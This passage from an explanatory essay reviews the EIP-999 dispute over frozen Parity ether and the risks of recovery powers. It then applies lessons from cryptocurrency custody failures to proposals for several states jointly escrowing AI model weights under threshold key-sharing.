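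Etherchain, a site for looking up Ethereum transactions, held a poll. According to Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has ‘no intention of splitting Ethereum’ over 513,000 stranded ETH*, people voted by signing a message with their wallets, and each vote was weighted by the funds in the wallet. Bitcoinist gives the number of votes on each side, and Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Votes “No” to Rectifying Junior Developer Error that Froze $360 Million* gives percentages. The percentages do not match the vote counts, so they are presumably the weighted result.

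| Choice | Votes | Share of votes | Share of ether (presumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 330 | 51.6% | 55% |
| For | 300 | 46.9% | 39.4% |
| Don't care | 9 | 1.4% | 5.6% |

Only 639 wallets took part in the vote, and anyone with several wallets could vote more than once. Weighting votes by ether removed the advantage of using several wallets but gave the richest voters the most influence. Owners of the frozen wallets could also vote with their frozen ether. The Web3 Foundation held 60% of the frozen ether, so it could have cast by far the largest vote from the affected group, but the totals do not show whether it did.

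Schoedon said he did not endorse the vote, and some participants called it rigged. Ethereum's process for changing its rules had no agreed way to measure users' opinions, so neither side had to accept the result. Even a large majority could not have forced anyone to install the new software.

On 26 April Parity announced that it did not intend to split Ethereum over the funds. CoinDesk (2018) reported that Schoedon asked to advance EIP-999 again in July, which restarted the dispute.

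### The case for restoring the library

Johnson had opposed the four variants but favoured helping the Parity owners. He gave three conditions in CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune*: the cost must be low compared with the sum recovered, it must be clear who owns the funds, and the funds must definitely be locked. He thought the Parity case met all three.

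The wallets still had their lists of owners, so nobody would have to decide whose ether it was. There was also no thief to take it from. One participant in the forum discussion had lost money when hackers took 866 ether from another contract, and wanted that contract restored too. Another replied that this would mean taking ether from whoever now controlled it, whereas nobody controlled the Parity funds.

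Supporters could also point to the DAO fork. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract, and in 2016 a thief drained about $50 million from it. Ethereum then adopted a hard fork that moved 3.6 million ether so that investors could get their money back, whereas EIP-999 would not move any ether.

Opponents replied that the DAO fork had taken only from a thief, while unfreezing lost ether would slightly reduce everyone else's share of the usable supply. This objection is weak, since other holders' shares had grown only because of the accident. A stronger reason for caution is that the DAO fork split the network, as users who rejected it continued the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic.

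### The case against

Much of the opposition to EIP-999 concerned the precedent it would set. Many other people had lost ether through mistakes, but few had Parity's standing among developers. Critics expected large companies to spend less on audits and more on lobbying if they could hope for a rescue. They also feared that once developers had shown they could edit individual accounts, criminals would threaten the developers and governments would order them to freeze accounts.

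Some people believed that contracts between strangers are useful only if nobody can change them later, whatever the reason. They thought even a deserved exception would make this rule less dependable for everyone else.

Alex Van de Sande, an Ethereum developer, argued in the *EIP-999* thread that a split would cause trouble for every token and application, because each would then exist on both chains. A company that had issued a million tokens worth a dollar each would have two million in circulation but only a million dollars to redeem them, so it would have to refuse to redeem one set.

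A possible split complicates Johnson's first condition. Writing code to one address does almost no harm if nearly everyone accepts it, but if a large minority refuses, the damage could exceed the value of the frozen ether. Opponents could therefore make the fork not worth doing just by being determined enough to stay on the old chain.

Schoedon wrote in the *EIP-999* thread that the objections to EIP-867 and EIP-999 contradicted each other. People rejected EIP-867 because they thought recovery should be a rare exception, not a standard procedure, he wrote, and then rejected EIP-999 because it made an exception for one group instead of giving everyone a procedure. Some people opposed both because they wanted no recoveries at all, so no redesign could have satisfied everyone.

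### Where the proposal and the money stand

In late November 2026, the official list of Ethereum Improvement Proposals showed EIP-999 as withdrawn by its author, without giving a reason. The list's rules don't allow anyone to revive a withdrawn proposal under its old number, but the idea can be submitted as a new proposal.

All 513,774 ether remains frozen, including the Web3 Foundation's roughly 306,000. A scheme announced in November 2025 would give the owners substitute tokens backed by donors, but the ether would stay locked.

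The proposal in the *EIP-XXXX* thread, written on behalf of affected owners, would restore the original, unpatched code of any shared library that met six conditions. This is less risky than it would have been in 2018, because the 2024 change to SELFDESTRUCT would stop a stranger from deleting the library again.

The owners would have to consent. In the main version of the rule, restoration requires owners of at least 50% of the affected ether to agree and owners of less than 10% to object. The Web3 Foundation has about 60%, so it could meet the 50% requirement or block the restoration on its own. If too many owners are unreachable, an alternative applies once 30% have responded. Owners of at least 83% of the respondents' ether must then be in favour, and owners of less than 10% against. The 83% requirement is redundant, because if less than 10% is against, more than 90% must be in favour.

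Another condition is that the person who destroyed the library must have had no authorised connection to it or to the wallets. This is harder to check because the proposal admits only evidence from the blockchain. An insider can create a new address in seconds and use it to destroy the library, and the blockchain would show only an address with no history.

The proposal's supporters want a decision on the claim before Ethereum reorganises its storage under a plan called Verkle, because they fear that Ethereum will then start removing long-unused data, including the frozen wallets. This deadline looks less firm than they suggest, because the official list classes the main Verkle proposal as stagnant, meaning inactive for at least six months. But drafts for other storage designs are still active, so the problem could return. The restoration proposal was not on the list.

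### What a recovery power costs

Anyone who can restore access when the owners' keys no longer work can also override owners whose keys still work. A recovery power therefore reduces the risk of lockout but gives thieves another target.

Take the 8-of-9 rule from earlier, with a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of theft for each key. The chance of lockout is 7.1%, and the chance of theft is about one in 3 billion. Now suppose five other people hold recovery keys with the same risks, and any three of them can move the money. A permanent lockout now also requires the loss of three recovery keys, so its chance falls to

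0.071 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.00008,

or about 0.008%. But a thief can now ignore the nine original keys and steal three recovery keys, which has a chance of about one in 860.

A delay can reduce that risk. If every recovery has to wait 90 days, as in Parity's variant B, and the owners notice and cancel nine out of ten wrongful attempts, the chance of theft falls to about one in 8,600. Someone also has to decide how many owners must agree to cancel a recovery. If one is enough, a single dishonest owner can block a genuine recovery, but if cancelling takes eight signatures, owners who have lost two keys can't stop a thief who uses the recovery keys.

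Limiting what the recovery keys can do is safer still. Parity could have stored in each wallet the addresses of two libraries written by different teams, and let the recovery holders do nothing except switch from one to the other. A thief with three recovery keys could then have switched libraries but not installed a program that stole the ether, though both libraries would still have had to be sound.

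Powers that people improvise after a loss work differently:

| | Agreed beforehand | Improvised after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Named holders, under a fixed threshold | Developers, and the users who adopt their software |
| How long it takes | A fixed delay | Unknown |
| What can change | Only what the rules list | Anything the new software changes |
| How someone can refuse | By not depositing | By staying on the old chain |

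Improvising a recovery power after a lockout has one advantage, since thieves cannot steal recovery keys that do not exist. But the owners have no assurance that anyone will help. The DAO's investors got a fork within weeks, Harmony's users opposed a fork that would have reimbursed victims of the bridge theft, and the owners of the frozen Parity funds are still waiting after nine years. The outcome depended on how much support each group could gather as well as the strength of its claim.

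Agreeing on a power beforehand doesn't make it safe. For instance, a 3-of-5 group can rewrite the rules of Ronin's old bridge without any delay. Depositors should be able to find out who holds such a power, what it can change and how long they would have to object. They can then decide whether protection against lockout is worth the added risk of theft.

A hard fork can change a ledger, but it can't recreate a lost decryption key like the one in the IACR's election. Holders of a divided decryption key have to arrange for recovery while they still have the key, for example by dividing a second copy among other people. No contract can enforce a 90-day wait on those people, because they can read the encrypted file as soon as enough of them combine their shares.

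## Applying the checks to model weights held by several states

On 2 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave several European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, one of the most capable AI models (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, *Access is Not Safety*, 2026). The model can find flaws in critical software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, and the organisations lost access. The government lifted the order around 1 July, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the department kept the power to withdraw access again.

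Companies that used the affected models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the order bound the model's supplier, so customers lost access whichever platform they had paid. Weight escrow could protect a state against such an order, because the state would depend on the other holders of key shares instead of the developer. The failures of cryptocurrency custody suggest what the state should check first, although these checks are inferences because none of the failures involved model weights.

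### What the proposals specify about keys

The most specific proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. In it, several governments jointly develop AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the nine agreed. A footnote in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing "or a similar method".

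MacAskill does not say who would create the shares, back them up or replace a lost one, and his draft treaty has no clause about them. He adds the condition "if technically feasible". He describes the note as a work in progress and does not plan to develop it further.

It is also unclear what each state would hold. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), an earlier report by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, used an international satellite organisation as its example. A reply in the forum thread of the same name suggested giving founding members "encrypted chunks of the weights". If each of nine states held a different ninth of the file, losing one piece could make the model unusable. With shares of the decryption key instead, every state could keep a full encrypted copy of the file, and any six could combine their shares to open it. The two-thirds rule and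 the footnote suggest that states would hold shares of the key.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a different rule, "shared model governance", in which nobody can train or run a model unless all the parties agree. Each party might hold some of the model's parameters, or a share of every parameter. With nine parties, this is a 9-of-9 rule, so any one of them could stop the model.

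At the other extreme, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led project among allies in which licensed companies or agencies in each member state could receive the full weights if their security was good enough. Other states could not then cut off a holder's access, but a thief could steal the weights by breaking into any one holder.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a developer could install its model on tamper-resistant devices in another state, so that the state could use the model but not read the weights. The paper calls this "irrevocable private black box access". A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that the developer could charge a market price for this access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About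 AI Development* (2025) describes a related method, in which the developer encrypts the weights so that only chosen chips can decrypt them. In both cases, the state's access lasts only as long as the hardware works.

| Proposal | What a state would hold | Who must agree before the state can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Part of the encrypted weights or a share of their key | Six of nine founding members |
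| *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* | Some parameters, or a share of each | All parties |
| Belfield | A full copy, through a licensed company or agency | No other state, once the copy has arrived |
| *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* | Devices that run the model without revealing it | No other state, once the model is on the devices |

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that middle-sized economies build frontier models together. They say such a partnership would guarantee its members access, but they do not specify who would hold the keys.

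RAND (2024) gives much more detail on security, but it considers one company protecting its own weights. At the third of its five security levels, several people, including a senior executive, must approve every full copy, and at most 20 people may have the power to make one. The fifth level is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any other way to get access or retrieve a key.

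That policy makes theft harder by accepting a higher risk of lockout. RAND deals only with theft, not availability. A company with another copy of its model could tolerate losing a key, but a state whose only access depends on that key could not. RAND also concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve the fifth level, which matters because other states are among the most likely thieves.

### What exists so far

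No group of states appears to jointly hold the key to a model. The working tools closest to this leave one party in charge.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a company can run its model on a customer's machines without showing the customer the weights. The design uses confidential computing, in which a protected part of the hardware shields a program from the machine's operator. The steps are roughly these:

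1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The customer starts the approved program on its own machine.
3. The machine supplies signed evidence, called attestation, of which hardware and software it is running.
4. If the evidence meets the owner's conditions, the machine receives the key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The owner alone sets the conditions, so the customer has no guarantee that they will stay the same. The Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance* includes a proof of concept with the same two roles: a "custodian" who owns the model and a "borrower" who runs it.

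Several states could adapt the design. Each would check the evidence and release one share, and the protected hardware would assemble the key once it had five shares. No operator would then see the whole key. But every state would rely on the same evidence from one chip maker, much as Bybit's signers relied on one display.

The vendor private.me advertises software that splits weights among several storage locations, so that any k of n pieces can rebuild the model. The only evidence that it works is the vendor's own description of an early version. Even if the software works as described, one company could control all the locations, and whoever rebuilds the model gets a complete copy.

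In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms for overseeing AI chips and finds that those most needed to verify treaties are the least mature. He cites an estimate that building limits and meters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that widespread use would take another four years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes international verification only as a possible use of hardware custody of weights.

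### What Forethought's six-of-nine rule would allow

Under Forethought's rule, six stolen shares would be enough for a theft, and four lost or withheld shares would be enough for a lockout. These numbers do not show how independent the founding members are. Five of the nine (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. MacAskill includes them partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, but those arrangements are also a reason for caution about counting the five as independent controllers.

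Under a six-of-nine rule, the five allies would need one more state to decrypt the weights, so the other four founding members could block them by all refusing. Under a five-of-nine rule, the allies could decrypt the weights without the other four.

The key rule also conflicts with the voting rule. Releasing the weights would take two-thirds of the votes, and the US would have 52%, so it could block any vote to release them. But any six of the other eight founding members would have enough key shares to decrypt the weights without US agreement, even if a treaty forbade it.

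MacAskill wants the encryption to stop the US from taking control of the project's data centres once the AI exists. Half of them would be on US territory. Encryption alone protects the weights only while they are stored. A machine needs them in usable form to answer a question, so a government that seized a data centre while the model was running might not need anybody's share. Confidential computing would make this harder. RAND's experts agreed strongly that it was the right next step, though RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024.

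As a further safeguard, the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If each leader could use them alone, any one state could stop the project. In case the US does not accept this, a footnote offers a milder version in which each member owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only those. A dissatisfied government could then remove only its own share of the computing power, and it could not reverse that decision.

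### Nine states and one cloud provider

The escrow with a 5-of-9 rule, described earlier, has nine member states, A to I. States A, B, C and D keep their shares with the same cloud provider. State E runs its own server but has asked that provider to answer decryption requests for it during outages. States F, G, H and I have no connection to the provider or to one another, except that all nine states use the same decryption program.

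The provider can therefore use five shares, so an intruder can decrypt the weights by breaching the provider alone, even though the rule seems to require five break-ins. Ronin had the same weakness.

The delegation is worse than permission to send requests to E's server, because it has to work while that server is down, so the provider must have a standby copy of E's share. That copy may remain after E cancels the arrangement. Refreshing the shares does not help if the provider keeps all five of its old ones. Unless someone can verify that the provider has deleted at least one of them, the states have to encrypt the weights again under a new key and destroy every copy of the old encrypted file.

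If the provider goes out of business and its shares are lost, E, F, G, H and I have exactly five shares left. The escrow still works, but one more failure or refusal would lock everyone out. A failure at E would also be more serious than before, because the provider meant to stand in for it is gone.

Raising the threshold to six would stop the theft and cause a lockout instead:

| Arrangement | Shares exposed by breaching one provider | Shares left if that provider is lost |
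|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9, as described | 5, enough for theft | 5, no spare |
| 6-of-9, same hosting | 5, one too few | 5, lockout |
| 5-of-9, three providers with three shares each | 3, two too few | 6, one spare |

Spreading the shares over three providers improves both counts, as long as none of them can use another's shares. A thief would have to breach two providers, and a lockout would require losing two.

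None of these arrangements helps if the decryption program fails. If an update makes it reject valid shares, the file stays locked even when all nine shares are intact and all nine governments are willing, much as the owners of Parity's wallets could not move their funds. A deliberate safety measure can also block valid requests. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires software to "fail closed", meaning it must withhold the key if the evidence does not match the expected values. If someone enters a wrong expected value, every honest request fails too.

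The states could keep a second program, written by another team and tested on the same file. Unlike the owners of the frozen Parity wallets, they would not need a hard fork to switch to it, because decryption is only arithmetic on data they already have. But the second program adds code that could leak the key, so the states should keep it offline until they need it.

### A checklist and the evidence behind it

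A state considering such an escrow can ask six questions before it accepts the promise of access. They are inferred from cryptocurrency failures and, for the fifth, partly from the IACR's failed election. Nobody has tried them on model weights.

1. Who can use each share? Ask for the access settings of every machine that holds a share, and a list of the people and programs that can sign in to it. The treaty's list of holders is not enough, because at Ronin the owner of a key was not the only party who could use it. In the example, the answer for five shares includes the cloud provider.
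2. What do the holders have in common? Ask for hosting contracts, suppliers of chips and software, and the names of outside administrators. Multichain's nodes shared one cloud account, which a list of nodes would not have revealed. For states, the answer should also cover alliances and the governments that can give orders to each supplier.
3. Which delegations remain open? Ask each holder for a complete export of its permissions with their expiry dates. For any delegation that has ended, ask when the holders last refreshed the shares and what happened to the old ones. An expired permission does not prove that the standby copy is gone.
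4. Which component can disable everything? Follow one decryption from the first request to a running model, then repeat it in a rehearsal with each component switched off in turn. Parity's library would have failed this test. In the example the list includes the decryption program and, if there is only one copy, the encrypted file.
5. When did the holders last test recovery? Ask for a dated record of a decryption that used the backups and only five shares. Two such tests can cover all nine states, with one state taking part in both. Fireblocks discovered in a drill that it couldn't decrypt its backup, but by then the keys were already guarding money.
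6. Who can override the rule? Ask who can change the threshold, replace the program, order a supplier to stop or restore access some other way. A small group could rewrite the rules of Ronin's old bridge without consulting its operators. In June 2026 one government department could end foreign access to a model, although it held none of the model's keys.

Some governments will refuse to answer. Ahmadvand and colleagues withhold a token's score if they cannot assess one of the bridges that could release the assets behind it. A state can likewise withhold its assessment, or it can assume the worst for both theft and lockout. If F will not disclose where it keeps its share, the others should count it as within the provider's reach when checking for theft, and as lost with the provider when checking for lockout. A breach of the provider would then expose six shares, and its closure would leave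 four when five are needed.

The answers also go out of date. Ahmadvand and colleagues' system pairs each question with the ledger change that should trigger a new check. In an escrow without a ledger, the treaty would have to require each holder to report changes such as a new host, a new version of the program or a new administrator.

Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements should aim to be tamper-evident, as with nuclear inspections, so that interference leaves a trace. Inspectors then don't have to prove that tampering is impossible. Seals on the machines that hold the shares, for example, would show inspectors that someone had opened a machine, though perhaps only after the share had been taken.

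### Proving what is in escrow

Outsiders could read Harmony's two-of-four rule and the amount in its bridge from a public ledger, but the members of a weight escrow would have no such record. Even a state with a valid share could not tell from the encrypted file whether it contained the promised model, an older version or random data.

A state should ask for a test when the developer deposits the encrypted weights file. The holders could decrypt the file on a protected machine, put the same questions to this copy and to the model in public use, and compare the answers. They could then publish a hash of the encrypted file, so that each state can confirm later that nobody has swapped it. They would have to repeat the test for every new version, and each test briefly exposes the weights.

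The states could also keep a shared log of decryption requests, with a copy in each capital. This would make it hard to deny or alter a request made through the official system. But five governments that secretly pooled their shares could decrypt the file on their own machine without leaving an entry in the log.

### A theft without a missing balance

A thief who obtains five shares and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights anywhere, while the original stays in place and keeps working. The Ronin theft came to light when a withdrawal failed, but no user of a model will notice that someone else has a copy. An accounting check would have exposed the forged Ronin withdrawals, but no similar check would detect copied weights, because copying them doesn't reduce any total.

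Recovering from a theft is even harder with model weights than with cryptocurrency. Exchanges froze some of the money stolen from Harmony, but nobody can freeze a copied file, and its movements leave no public trail. Sky Mavis could repay its users, but no payment by the members of an escrow would make stolen weights secret again.

Replacing the keys after a break-in also protects model weights less than it protects a bridge's funds, because a thief with the old file and the old key shares can still read the weights.

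### How long a data limit delays a full copy

A rate limit on a bridge caps the loss at an amount that grows with the time taken to respond. For weights, the limit would apply to how much data can leave the secure system. Part of a model may be of little use, so a limit can prevent the whole loss if someone notices the theft and stops it before a full copy gets out, but it gives no protection after that.

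In RAND's illustrative figures, frontier models may take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more, and each of at most 50 approved researcher accounts might take out one gigabyte of results a month. RAND also suggests capping the total taken out each year at, for example, 1% of the size of the weights. A thief can compress the weights and may need only part of them, so RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the full size.

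| Outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy the useful tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher, 1 gigabyte a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| 50 researchers, 1 gigabyte a month each | 20 months | 2 months |
| Total cap of 1% a year | 100 years | 10 years |

For a model of this size, the two suggestions conflict. Fifty full quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times the 1% cap. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could have a useful copy in two months, so the total cap matters much more than the personal quotas. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

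Another weakness of escrow is that the key shares are small enough to steal quickly, even under a data limit. An encryption key of the length RAND recommends takes up 32 bytes, and five shares take up about 160 bytes. At 400 kilobytes an hour, another of RAND's illustrative limits, a thief could copy all five in under two seconds. If all nine states keep a copy of the encrypted file, the thief can take that file from the least careful state and the shares from wherever they are stored. A data limit on the machine that runs the model would not affect either theft.

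A strict limit also slows releases that the states have agreed to. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a state that was promised a terabyte would wait about 285 years to receive it all. The escrow therefore needs a faster route for agreed releases, and the answer to the sixth question should include whoever controls that route.

### Holders who collude or refuse

The Ronin and Harmony thieves were outsiders who had to break in. In a weight escrow, the parties most able to misuse the shares already hold them. Stronger security at each holder does not stop five governments from combining their shares, so a checker has to identify which groups of five have common interests, as well as which groups a thief could breach.

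A state may also withhold its share, on its own initiative or under pressure. Companies that run bridge validators usually lose business if withdrawals stop, but a government may gain from a stoppage if the state waiting for access is a rival. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that US exemptions for trusted partners in June 2026 made it possible to restore access selectively, making access a diplomatic tool. Five states holding shares under a 5-of-9 rule could bargain in the same way.

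*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers what the US could hand over as a pledge of good conduct, describes further problems with escrow between states. The depositor might use powerful AI to steal the assets back, and the holder might destroy them. The paper considers AI chips promising as a pledge. The US could house them in a country over which it has little control and still use them remotely.

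Chips make a better pledge than weights because a depositor can keep a copy of weights but not of chips. A retained copy defeats an escrow meant to stop any one state from using the model alone, as in MacAskill's proposal. If the escrow is instead meant to guarantee access for a state that might otherwise be cut off, the copy does no harm and can restore the model after a lockout.

But the state would then depend on the developer's goodwill and on the government that can give the developer orders. A contract could require the developer to deposit the weights again after a lockout, but the order of June 2026 suggests that the state might not be able to rely on such a clause when it most needed to.

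### A second escrow

Unlike the frozen Parity ether, model weights can be copied, so the holders could encrypt a second copy under a different key and divide that key among nine other institutions. Like a set of recovery keys, this second escrow would make a lockout less likely but let a thief choose the easier target. Ahmadvand and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tokens on several blockchains, where shared assets are only as safe as the weakest bridge.

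If only the number of holders mattered, one large escrow would be better than two small ones. With 18 independent holders and a 10-of-18 rule, a thief needs ten shares, and a lockout occurs if nine are lost. With two separate 5-of-9 escrows, a lockout requires ten lost shares, five in each escrow, but a thief needs only five shares from one of them.

A second escrow is useful because it can avoid the first one's dependencies. If the decryption program, the cloud provider and the encrypted file are all different, a failure in one disables only one escrow. If both escrows use the same program, the second adds a target for thieves but little protection against lockout. A checker should therefore go through the six questions for each escrow separately, then repeat the second and fourth for the two together.

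### Weights that go out of date

Even a temporary lockout can destroy the value of the promise. The ether in Parity's wallets would be as useful as any other ether if someone released it tomorrow, but a locked model falls behind newer ones. Ansari cites research showing that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continues, a model locked for two years will compete with models trained with about 16 times as much computing power.

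Losing access to a model for even a few weeks may matter for cybersecurity. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that attackers can use freely available models that are close to the frontier, whatever happens to a state's official access. A state that loses its best defensive model for a month may face attacks during that month that getting the model back doesn't undo.

The states should therefore agree on a maximum outage as well as a threshold. If the holders promise to restore access within three days, they should show in tests that they can assemble five shares, start the backup program and run the model in that time. They also need enough chips. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth as much operational computing power for AI as the US, so a European state could receive the weights on time and still be unable to run the model for everyone who needs it.

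The escrow also needs a deadline for deposits. If the developer releases a new model every few months but made its last deposit two years ago, all nine shares may work and still open a model that the state no longer wants. The record of each deposit should give the version and date, and the treaty should say how soon the developer must deposit each new version.
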